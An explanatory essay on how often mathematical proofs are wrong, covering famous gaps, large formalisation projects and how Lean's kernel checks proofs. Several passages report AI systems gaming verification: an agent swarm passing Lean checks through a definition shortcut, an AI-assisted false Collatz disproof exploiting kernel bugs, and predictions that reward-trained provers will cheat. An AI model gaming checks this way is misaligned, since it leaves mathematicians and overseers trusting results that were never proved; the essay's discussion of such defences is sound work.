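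Voevodsky proposed univalent foundations as a replacement for set theory. In set theory every object is a set, and the choice of encoding creates accidental facts. In Grayson's example, 2 is an element of 4 if one defines 4 as {0, 1, 2, 3} but not if one defines it as {3}, although both definitions lead to the same arithmetic. Univalent foundations start from types. For any two elements x and y of a type there is another type, x = y, whose elements are the ways of identifying x with y, much like the paths between two points of a space. A type is a proposition if any two of its elements are equal, and a set if x = y is always a proposition. Higher levels allow several different identifications between two elements, then identifications between those, and so on. Under the univalence axiom, identifying two types amounts to giving an equivalence between them, so anything proved about one type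 carries over to every equivalent type.

Types therefore behave like weak ∞-groupoids. Voevodsky's way of encoding mathematics takes homotopy types as the basic objects and expresses other mathematics in terms of them. He described this as a reversal of the idea of Grothendieck's that he and Kapranov had tried to prove. Although their theorem was false, nLab's *homotopy hypothesis* explains that Grothendieck's idea is a proven theorem for the usual definition of ∞-groupoid and fails only for the strict one.

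The proof assistant Coq could already handle the new foundations because its formal language is close to the one Voevodsky started from. He organised a special year on these foundations at Princeton in 2012–13 with Steve Awodey and Thierry Coquand. Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* reports that more than thirty mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists took part, and that a group including Voevodsky then began building UniMath, a library of formal proofs. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant for his own mathematics and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

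### How serious other mathematicians thought the problem was

Voevodsky thought that errors were accumulating as mathematics became more complex. He also told Nautilus that standards were slipping because authors racing to publish leave out details and their students learn to do the same. Few mathematicians journalists asked about his programme shared his urgency. Michael Harris of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that, as far as he could tell, the drive to mechanise proof checking did not strongly motivate most mathematicians. John Conway said he preferred to think and was not interested in proofs by computer, though he did not mind if others used them. Edward Frenkel of Berkeley welcomed computer verification, though he insisted that discoveries come from insight rather than computation.

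These are mostly opinions about computers, and they give no estimate of how often published proofs are wrong. Josef Urban cited Voevodsky's slides on a mailing list as evidence of faulty proofs in advanced mathematics. The logician Harvey Friedman (2014), in *formal proofs*, then asked a more useful question: which parts of mathematics had the problem, and what did the specialists in them think? The slides can't be used to answer this because they describe only two errors in Voevodsky's own work, which ran to about sixty papers by Nautilus's count, and two by other people in neighbouring fields.

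The known damage was also small. Every application of the motivic lemma survived, and hardly anyone was relying on the groupoid theorem by the time Voevodsky gave it up, so one can reasonably say that the community coped. In the motivic case, however, it was lucky that the weaker lemma was enough, because the people using the paper had not known they needed it.

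## Long proofs that checking confirmed or repaired

Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, announced his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Referees found the fault in the proof about two months after they began reading it, before any journal had published it. Mathematicians had relied on Voevodsky's faulty lemma for six or seven years before anyone noticed the mistake.

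### Katz's questions about Wiles's manuscript

According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, and the editor divided it among six reviewers. One was Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles's at Princeton. For two months Katz and Luc Illusie, a French mathematician, went through every logical step in Katz's section. When they could not follow a line, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back a fix. In late August Wiles's answer to one question did not satisfy them. Wiles looked at the step again and realised he could not justify it.

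The step came near the end of a long chain of reductions. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, then y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve with unusual properties. Ken Ribet had proved that this curve cannot be modular, meaning that it cannot come from a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function. Wiles set out to show that every curve of a broad type that includes this one is modular, which would rule out any such solution. He compared two rings, R and T, which are systems of quantities that one can add and multiply. R describes all the objects of a certain kind that such a curve could give rise to, and T describes only those that come from modular forms. If R and T are the same, the curve is modular. Wiles had proved that they are the same if a certain finite group, the Selmer group, has no more elements than a number he could compute from T.

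The proof therefore depended on an upper bound for the size of one group. Matthias Flach had shown, in a similar setting, that multiplying any element of the group by a known number gives zero. That alone does not limit the group's size. For example, if multiplying every element by 12 gives zero, the group can have 12 elements, or 12², or 12³. To get a bound, Wiles tried to extend Flach's construction to an Euler system, a large family of elements linked to one another by exact rules. Katz's question led Wiles to see that his construction was incomplete.

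In December 1993 Wiles announced that the calculation was unfinished and that he expected to complete it soon with the ideas from his Cambridge lectures. He worked on it until September 1994, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and succeeded by returning to an approach he had discarded. The new argument does not use an Euler system. Taylor and Wiles choose extra primes that make both rings grow by a controlled amount, and deduce from the pattern of growth that R and T coincide in the simplest case. Wiles's counting argument then covers the remaining cases. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, writes that their joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". The bound Wiles had wanted follows from the new proof, so his claim about the size of the group was true, though he had not proved it.

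In 1993, nobody could have known that the gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be repaired. Yoichi Miyaoka had announced a proof of the theorem in 1988, but specialists found a serious problem within weeks, and his approach never produced a proof. Wiles's gap was still open in June 1994, when the *New York Times* ran the headline "A Year Later, Snag Persists In Math Proof" (listed in UC Irvine's *The Saga of Andrew Wiles 1988-1995*).

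The refereeing of Wiles's manuscript is the clearest success for human checking of a long proof in parts. The editor divided the argument among the reviewers, and those who read the faulty part refused to accept one step. They did not need a counterexample or any reason to doubt the theorem. Katz, one of these readers, had already heard the material early in 1993, when Wiles lectured on it in a graduate course at Princeton, largely so that Katz could check it. Katz missed the gap in the lectures but found it when he read the text line by line and could insist on an answer to every question.

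Each part the referees checked, though, was a substantial section of the manuscript, far larger than a single step. Two leading specialists spent two months on one part, far longer than a referee normally spends on a whole paper. Wiles answered every question and, when pressed, looked for the fault himself. A reviewer with a weaker grasp of the subject might have accepted his first reply in August, since his earlier replies had all been good.

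### The odd order theorem in Coq

The classification of finite simple groups depends on Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof of 1963, which group theorists accepted, used and gradually rewrote. After formalising the proof of the four-colour theorem, Gonthier chose to formalise Feit and Thompson's proof next, partly because it draws on several areas of algebra, so his team would have to build a library that others could use.

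*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and thirteen colleagues, reports a complete formal proof in Coq, finished in September 2012 after six years of work. The formalization runs to about 150,000 lines, of which about 40,000 correspond to the proof itself. The rest is a library covering linear algebra, Galois theory, group representations and other background that the textbooks take for granted. Gonthier writes that the library let the team produce a formal proof "comparable in size and abstraction level" to the 250-page textbook version.

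The team corrected small mistakes in the source texts as they went and reported nothing that put the theorem in doubt. This is good news about human checking, but the team worked from two later books, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and the other by Thomas Peterfalvi, which simplify the proof that referees read in 1963. Specialists had therefore spent more than thirty years reworking the argument before anyone checked it by computer. Rewriting a proof to explain it better is slow, but it probably checks the proof more thoroughly than refereeing does, because the writer has to rebuild each step. Hales and his colleagues started from a much newer text and found a more serious gap in it.

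### Scholze's doubts about his own theorem

Most formalisation projects begin with a theorem that experts regard as settled. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, asked for one because he was unsure of his own proof. Scholze (2020), in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, challenged the people who work with proof assistants to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. It belongs to condensed mathematics, their replacement for the usual theory of topological spaces, which combines badly with algebra. The theorem takes real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a space of measures that depends on p′, and a complete normed space V of a type that depends on p. It says that the groups

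Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V)

are zero for every i ≥ 1. These groups measure the obstructions to carrying maps out of the space of measures through algebraic constructions. Because they vanish, Clausen and Scholze can treat real analysis largely as algebra.

Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof. He and Clausen had written it down, but he thought nobody else had dared to go through the details. Study groups around the world were reading their lecture notes, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this theorem. He expected others to use the theorem without reading its proof, so their work might never expose a mistake. He also worried that he could persuade people of a wrong argument, because he had once satisfied several leading mathematicians with a proof of another well-known conjecture that contained a fatal mistake. "I still have some small lingering doubts," he wrote, in a passage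 quoted by Lean (2026), the organisation that develops the proof assistant.

Johan Commelin led the team that took up Scholze's challenge. The project's description, *lean liquid*, dates the completion of the first half to 28 May 2021, less than six months after Scholze's post. This half was Theorem 9.4, the technical core and the part that worried Scholze most. The team finished the rest on 14 July 2022, as the Lean community announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

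The theorem was correct and its proof needed only minor corrections, but one of them shows why Scholze had been nervous. Theorem 9.4 states that there are constants that depend on how far along a sequence of spaces one goes, but that work for every finite set S and every space V. The proof is an induction in which the constants from one stage are used in the next, so a step that needs a larger constant than claimed could invalidate the whole argument. The correction concerned the norm, or length, of an element in a quotient space. Such an element is a class of vectors, and its length is the greatest lower bound of their lengths. If the vectors have lengths 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, the class has length 1, but no vector in it does. An argument that picks a vector of the same length as its class is then wrong. One can pick a vector that is at most 1% longer, but the later constants have to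 account for the extra 1%.

The repair needed only small changes. Scholze said that an informal reader would probably have overlooked the error, and that it was exactly the kind of slip he had been worried about. To find the error, a checker needs only the definition of the length of a class and the sentence that picks the vector. But that sentence looks harmless, and it is true in the finite-dimensional examples that most people would try first.

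Scholze also learned something about why his proof works. When he posed the challenge, he did not understand why the argument had to leave the real numbers and pass through a ring of power series with integer coefficients. The team had to formalise some convex geometry, which made him realise that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. Commelin found a simpler construction to replace a tool whose existence depends on a hard theorem from topology. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". He had struggled to find the proof because he could not keep all its objects in mind at once, and he thought readers would have the same trouble.

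The team used Lean to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. In his talk *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, subtitled "A case study in epistemology of proof", Commelin (2023) lists eleven collaborators besides Scholze, along with "many others". A contributor could prove one lemma while knowing little about the theorem it served. Advocates of decomposed checking hope to divide work this way, but here Lean checked both the individual steps and how they fitted together. The project is therefore weak evidence about what the same people would have achieved by reading the proof.

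### A formula misquoted in 1965

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London officially started a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in October 2024. The work turned up a flaw that no one had been looking for. Buzzard had promised his funder, the British research council EPSRC, to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, which meant formalising a good deal of older theory. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) included the flaws found in old mathematics among the project's unexpected consequences.

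The best-documented gap is in the theory of divided powers, which makes sense of xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot divide by n!. For example, the 2-adic integers allow division by odd numbers but not by 2. They still contain 2⁴/4!, which is 2/3, and in fact they contain 2ⁿ/n! for every n, because n! never has more factors of 2 than 2ⁿ has. A module M over a ring R is a collection of elements that one can add together and multiply by elements of R. It generates a most general ring with divided powers, written Γ_R(M). This ring is easy to define, but proving that it has divided powers is hard. Norbert Roby published a proof in 1965.

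Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, report that Roby's construction contained a mistake. It came from a formula for what happens when one enlarges the number system from R to S:

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) = Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

The symbol ⊗ stands for the enlarging. The formula means that building the ring first and enlarging afterwards gives the same result as enlarging first. Roby had proved this correctly in earlier work, but he later misquoted it, leaving out the enlargement on one side. The lemma he drew from the misquoted formula was false, which made his proof that Γ_R(M) has divided powers invalid.

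The theorem was never in serious doubt. In an appendix to their 1978 book on crystalline cohomology, Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a different proof that did not use the faulty lemma. Crystalline cohomology depends on divided powers. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, pointed Buzzard to the appendix. Buzzard says that when he told Ogus it had saved the project, Ogus replied that the appendix also contained several errors, but that he thought he knew how to fix them. By December 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written about 10,500 lines of Lean on the subject, but their formal proof that Γ_R(M) has divided powers was still incomplete.

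Roby's mistake can be found with one local check, by comparing the formula as quoted with the formula as proved. It survived for almost sixty years because, as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note, arithmetic geometers mostly treat these constructions as black boxes. The full details run to more than 100 pages. People were right to trust the result, but few of them can have trusted it because of the steps in Roby's proof. They had a large body of consistent later work, and at least some experts knew of another way to prove the result.

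### A complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard expected his project to take years, but in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a complete formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days that August. The proof follows an exposition of the Wiles and Taylor–Wiles argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard reports that he compiled the proof and that it passed a separate checking program. The argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. Other mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, so the two results together cover all odd prime exponents.

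Buzzard thinks the achievement shows a lot about what AI systems can formalise and essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. He had been 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the formal version faithfully follows the early literature. The result is valuable for a history of human checking because it confirms that experts were right to accept, in 1995, a repair to the gap they had found in 1993.

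The false statements that the run produced were the AI agents' own. Agents usually checked one another's statements before any agent tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and a second found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Soon after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass. However, Anthropic had also run Claude's proof through two external checkers.

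Buzzard is continuing his work. He still owes his funder additions to Lean's mathematical library and a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Claude formalised. He also hopes automatic formalisation will show whether he is right to worry about the literature of the Langlands program, the area of number theory around Wiles's theorem. Some papers there assume results that are "known to the experts", and a formal proof would show exactly what they assume.

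### Which proofs get checked, and which errors become famous

Teams have completed formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the odd order theorem, the Kepler conjecture, Scholze and Clausen's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, and none turned out to be false. When formalisers found faults in the existing texts, they or other experts could repair them, usually quickly. This fits Aschbacher's view that errors in a long proof are almost always correctable. It also suggests that small faults are normal even in proofs that many good mathematicians have studied.

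However, even if these five theorems were a random sample of those with long proofs, five successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 45% of such theorems being false. The sample is also far from random, because nobody spends years formalising a theorem that experts expect to be false. Most of these proofs had been public for over a decade before the formal version was finished, and specialists had rewritten several of them in the meantime. Scholze's theorem is the most informative of the five, because it was new, hardly anyone had read the proof, and Scholze himself had doubts about it, though small ones.

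The famous failures are also a selected sample, biased in the opposite direction. Kempe's proof and the groupoid theorem are well known because somebody found the error and the result mattered enough for people to keep discussing it. An error in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. The mathematical literature contains millions of articles, so a list of ten notorious false theorems establishes only a minimum error rate of a few papers per million. Journal correction notices cover more ordinary papers, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

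Many lists of famous errors also put Wiles's gap, which referees caught before publication, next to Kempe's, which readers missed for years. Counting both as failures makes human checking look worse than it is. So does leaving out the gaps that referees find and authors repair, which must be far more numerous, since hardly any of them become public.

To measure how often refereed papers contain errors, someone would have to draw papers at random and formalise each one. Until recently this would have taken too much work. Claude's proof used about six billion output tokens, roughly the units in which a language model writes, for thousands of pages of mathematics. An ordinary paper would need far fewer, if the library already contained the results it cites.

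## How a proof assistant checks a proof and what people must still judge

Formalising a random sample of papers would show how often refereed proofs fail, but only if people can rely on the formal proofs. A proof assistant checks every step itself, far more reliably than a referee does. People still have to judge whether it checked the right theorem, what the proof assumes, and whether the program works. In July 2026, for example, Lean accepted a false proof because of a bug in its kernel.

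### How Lean accepts or rejects a step

Lean users can write proofs with tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps, and they can also ask an AI model for help. Neither has to be reliable, because Lean translates the result into a proof term, a single expression in a much smaller language, and the kernel checks only that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion.

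In the kernel's language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an element of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying this function to a proof of P is one primitive inference, and the kernel checks that the input has the required type. To check a whole theorem, the kernel works out the proof's type from its parts and compares it with the statement the user claimed to prove. The two still match if they differ only by a calculation, such as 2 + 2 in one and 4 in the other.

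Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

```lean
theorem cancel_two (x y : ℤ) (h : 2 * x = 2 * y) : x = y :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ two_ne_zero h
```

The first line introduces integers x and y, an assumption h that 2x = 2y, and the conclusion x = y. The second line proves the conclusion by applying a cancellation rule from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The rule takes a proof that the common factor is not zero, here `two_ne_zero`, and a proof that the two products are equal, here h. Both inputs have the right type, so the result is a proof of x = y.

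The false proof that 2 = 1 used the same rule to cancel a − b. In Lean, that step would look like this:

```lean
theorem cancel_difference (a b : ℤ) (hab : a = b)
    (h : (a - b) * (a + b) = (a - b) * b) : a + b = b :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ hab h
```

Lean rejects the step because the rule requires a proof that a − b ≠ 0, and hab is a proof that a = b. In ordinary use, the front end, the part of Lean that translates the user's text, reports this mismatch before the kernel receives anything, but the kernel would reject the step too. A human checker could lose track of the condition that a − b ≠ 0, but in Lean the rule takes a proof of that condition as an input, so the step is incomplete without one.

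A proof assistant takes decomposed checking as far as it can go. Its kernel checks every step, including those that join lemmas, against the exact conditions of the rule and all the assumptions in force. Kempe's second interchange, for example, would have needed a proof that E's blue-yellow chain still avoided C after the first interchange, and no such proof exists.

Kernels can also check proofs at a scale no group of readers could match. In *Test "mathlib"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs different kernels on the same proofs, Lean's own kernel takes about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, and an independent checker called nanoda takes 16.

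Proof assistants therefore support the claim that if someone writes down every step and every small judgment is right, the conclusion follows. The case for decomposed checking also requires that people make those judgments well, and proof assistants are no evidence of that because a machine makes all of them.

### A provable version of the twin prime conjecture

The kernel confirms that a proof proves the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that this is the statement its author had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, states that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Yet Lean accepts the following:

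```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun N => ⟨N, fun h => absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl N)⟩
```

The mistake is the arrow, which means "if … then". It should be ∧, which means "and". As written, the theorem is only that some number p exists such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof sets p equal to N. Since N is not greater than itself, the condition is false, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. Every inference is valid, but the theorem establishes nothing about twin primes.

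Mistakes like this are common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, the problem sets used to test AI provers. The defects included missing assumptions and statements that were true only because their conditions could never hold. A wrong definition can be worse than a wrong statement, because it changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. The same survey describes a swarm of AI agents whose solutions to 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean's check by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

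A theorem also covers only what it states. *Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. When another agent tested the code, the only bugs it found were outside what the theorem covered.

People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, as Gonthier's 200 lines out of 60,000 suggest, but the amount varies. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Readers of the formal version of Scholze and Clausen's theorem have to know what its spaces of measures and Ext groups are and check that Lean's definitions match. When a proof uses two proof assistants, as in Hales's hand translation for the Kepler conjecture, someone must also compare the definitions in one with those in the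 other. Proving simple facts that ought to follow from a new definition is a good way to test it, though it can pass several such tests and still be wrong.

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a correct kernel does not protect against input that is logically sound but designed to fool a person. An adversary could change a definition so deep in the library that no referee would look at it, or hide the change with look-alike characters.

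### Axioms and missing proofs

Even a correctly stated theorem may rest on something nobody has proved. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a proof and come back to it later, or declare any statement as an axiom. According to Lean's reference manual, the blue check marks beside a theorem appear even when a result it relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists everything the theorem assumes, including any `sorry`. For an ordinary proof, it should list at most three standard axioms.

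*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a large AI-written formalisation in quantum computing theory, used automated checks of this sort. A project record from April 2026 lists one component, a proof of "classical soundness", as missing, and lists its placeholder among the axioms behind later results. Another check looked for theorems that assumed something very like their own conclusion. A kernel accepts such theorems because "if P, then P" is always true.

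Some proofs rely on a calculation that Lean runs as compiled code because the kernel would be too slow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published also relied on compiled code. It used a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not a bug in the kernel.

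The manual recommends different precautions for honest and malicious proofs, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious proofs, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file and is responsible for getting it right. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates its code from the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the proof's statement matches the trusted one and verifies the proof with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both.

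### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The remaining assumption is that the kernel is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. If it accepts even one, a determined cheat could use it to get any statement accepted, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Developers can guard against a bug in the kernel in three ways: test it, compare it with independently written kernels, or prove it correct. Lean Kernel Arena does the first two. It offers 140 files that a kernel should accept and 97 that it should reject, and anyone can submit a kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean, along with a proof that parts of it are correct. Even a full proof of correctness would rely on Lean's logic being consistent, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out.

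These safeguards failed together in the summer of 2026, over the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying the same rule. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

With the help of AI, Ramana Kumar produced what looked like a complete Lean proof that the conjecture is false, and he published it on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a roughly week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

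The bug concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their elements. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its elements contain another structure filled with elements of the same type, such as a tree made up of a list of smaller trees. To check a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which in this example stands for lists of trees. Some structures also take a phantom parameter, an input that doesn't appear in any of their contents. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the user had put there. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of a contradiction, and from there to a proof of any statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

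An ordinary user could not have made this mistake by accident, because Lean's front end checks those inputs and would have caught the invalid expression. But Lean also lets users write programs that send a definition straight to the kernel, as the disproof did. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check the phantom parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one part of a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a corrected version came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof got past both checkers because Lean's kernel never inspected the invalid expression and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted it.

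Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed and improved it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The release notice from Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through comparator, and advised people who had to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

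Less than a week before the report, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less of a threat because it could not get past comparator. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list a dozen changes to the kernel and related code, and describe five of them as fixing soundness problems. Two of those problems, including the Collatz bug, could get past comparator unless someone also ran an external checker. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems, all of which OpenAI had reported after AI systems tested Lean adversarially. The organisation behind Lean promised to spend more on testing and on independent checkers.

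### How much the bug damages trust in Lean

The disproof seems to have been a demonstration, not a mathematician's honest error. A co-author of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* writes that Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that he and others have proved correct. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including an AI model, could see the cheat. For instance, writing the faulty definition as ordinary Lean code immediately produced an error.

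*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) blames "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure and treats the episode as proof that a small trusted kernel is a flawed idea. De Moura's account doesn't support this explanation, since nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked. The criticism applies better to Carneiro's lean4lean, which had the Lean bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation.

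De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. He is right about accidental errors, since an honest proof is very unlikely to run into unrelated faults in two kernels. But someone who knows both faults can build a proof that exploits them, so the risk is no longer the product of two small probabilities. A third or fourth kernel would make this harder but not impossible.

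Lean's kernel also does more than some others, which leaves more room for bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the disproof in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, but he reasonably questions why Lean puts so much in the kernel. In HOL Light and the usual version of Isabelle, the kernel has no rule for inductive types. Software outside the kernel constructs them from simpler objects, and the kernel checks the construction like any other proof. Breitner has begun work on a similar translation for Lean.

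Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and take them 48 hours or more to expose. Max thinks it will happen. He argues that AI developers have a strong financial incentive to train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and he considers theorem proving the best of these tasks. He says such training consistently produces models that cheat, and he expects the same in Lean. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects models to cheat, but he thinks that the exploits will look suspicious and that programmers can examine an exported proof in too many ways for a trick to escape notice. They agree that people should treat a new definition as warily as a new axiom.

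Fixing a bug in a proof assistant's kernel has a wider effect than correcting an error in an ordinary proof. Voevodsky's correction fixed one lemma, whereas fixing a kernel removes the fault from every later check, and people can rerun old proofs to see whether any depended on it. Until somebody finds the bug, though, it can affect any proof checked with that kernel.

### The case that social checking is enough

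Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known argument against relying on formal proof in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. The three computer scientists were attacking plans to prove programs correct, but their argument begins with mathematics. Mathematicians, they wrote, believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere. Their belief doesn't come from a derivation from axioms, since almost no theorem has one or ever will. Formal verifications, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody will read, explain or build on them in this way, so they cannot earn the same confidence.

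This is a fair description of why people trusted theorems such as Roby's on divided powers. But the argument depends on colleagues reading the proofs closely, and several cases, including Voevodsky's lemma, suggest that they often do not. Proofs of results that few people use are read even less closely.

A program can check the 13 million lines behind the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody needs to discuss them. People do need to discuss the statement, the definitions and the kernel, which are short enough for that. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore also wrong to treat the formal proof as what must pass through the social process. People found and fixed the Collatz bug through such a process, in which one person published an exploit, another reduced it to its essentials, and a third reviewed the repair.

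Some mathematicians think the social process of checking proofs is no longer enough. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue that the difference between what a proof is in theory and how mathematicians use proofs in practice endangers the status of mathematics as an exact science, and that proof assistants could reconcile the two. "Endangers" seems too strong, because every theorem whose long proof teams have formalised so far has turned out to be true. A better reason for formal proof is that it would make confidence in a theorem depend less on who wrote the proof and how many people read it.

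### Unreadable proofs and lost understanding

Another complaint is that Lean proofs are tedious to read. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) replies that the kernel checks each line, so readers can spend the time they save on judging whether a result is significant and its proof illuminating. This is convincing if someone also explains the proof in ordinary language, because the main idea is usually hard to find in a formal proof alone.

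Losing understanding is a more serious worry. An author who has to persuade human readers must find reasons they can follow, and this often leads to a better proof. An AI system that only has to produce a proof the kernel accepts doesn't need to find such reasons. *The Industrialization of Noise* argues that automated proving fills archives with text nobody reads. Even Buzzard, who strongly favours formalisation, judged that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, which is evidence for this view.

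Formalising a proof can also help people understand it. Scholze came to understand his own proof better while other people formalised it, but they did it by hand and asked him questions for a year and a half. Their questions may have helped him more than the finished code did. De Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians most like Lean for letting them work with people they have never met. The kernel checks each contribution, so nobody has to know whether a stranger is careful. An AI agent can take the stranger's place and the project will still produce a checked theorem, but perhaps nobody will have learned why it is true.

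### What formalisation costs in 2026

For decades the simplest objection to formalizing proofs was the time and money it took. In 2008 Hales gave the standard benchmark as a week of work for each printed textbook page, or $150 a page at outsourced wages. At that rate, one person would need about two centuries to formalize the 10,000 pages on the finite simple groups. An ordinary 30-page research paper would take more than half a year, even if the proof assistant's library already contained everything the paper cites, which it usually did not. Few authors would have spent that long confirming a theorem that they and their referees already believed.

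AI systems have overturned this calculation for at least some kinds of mathematics. Claude's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is the most striking case, but smaller ones are better evidence about ordinary practice. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how researchers in system identification, the estimation of mathematical models from measured data, used an AI assistant to write Lean proofs of results in their field. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* announced that the company's AI system had formalised OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about a week after OpenAI made it public. This is the company's own account, though anyone can run the resulting file through a kernel.

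Making proofs easier to produce does not make their statements easier to check. The people who formalised the results on system identification still compared each formal statement with the original themselves. When translating a page took a week, the translator had time to notice a definition that looked wrong. An AI system that writes millions of lines in a few days may also write thousands of definitions, and the people responsible have to work out which ones the final theorem depends on and read those. A similar question arose about the AI-written work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

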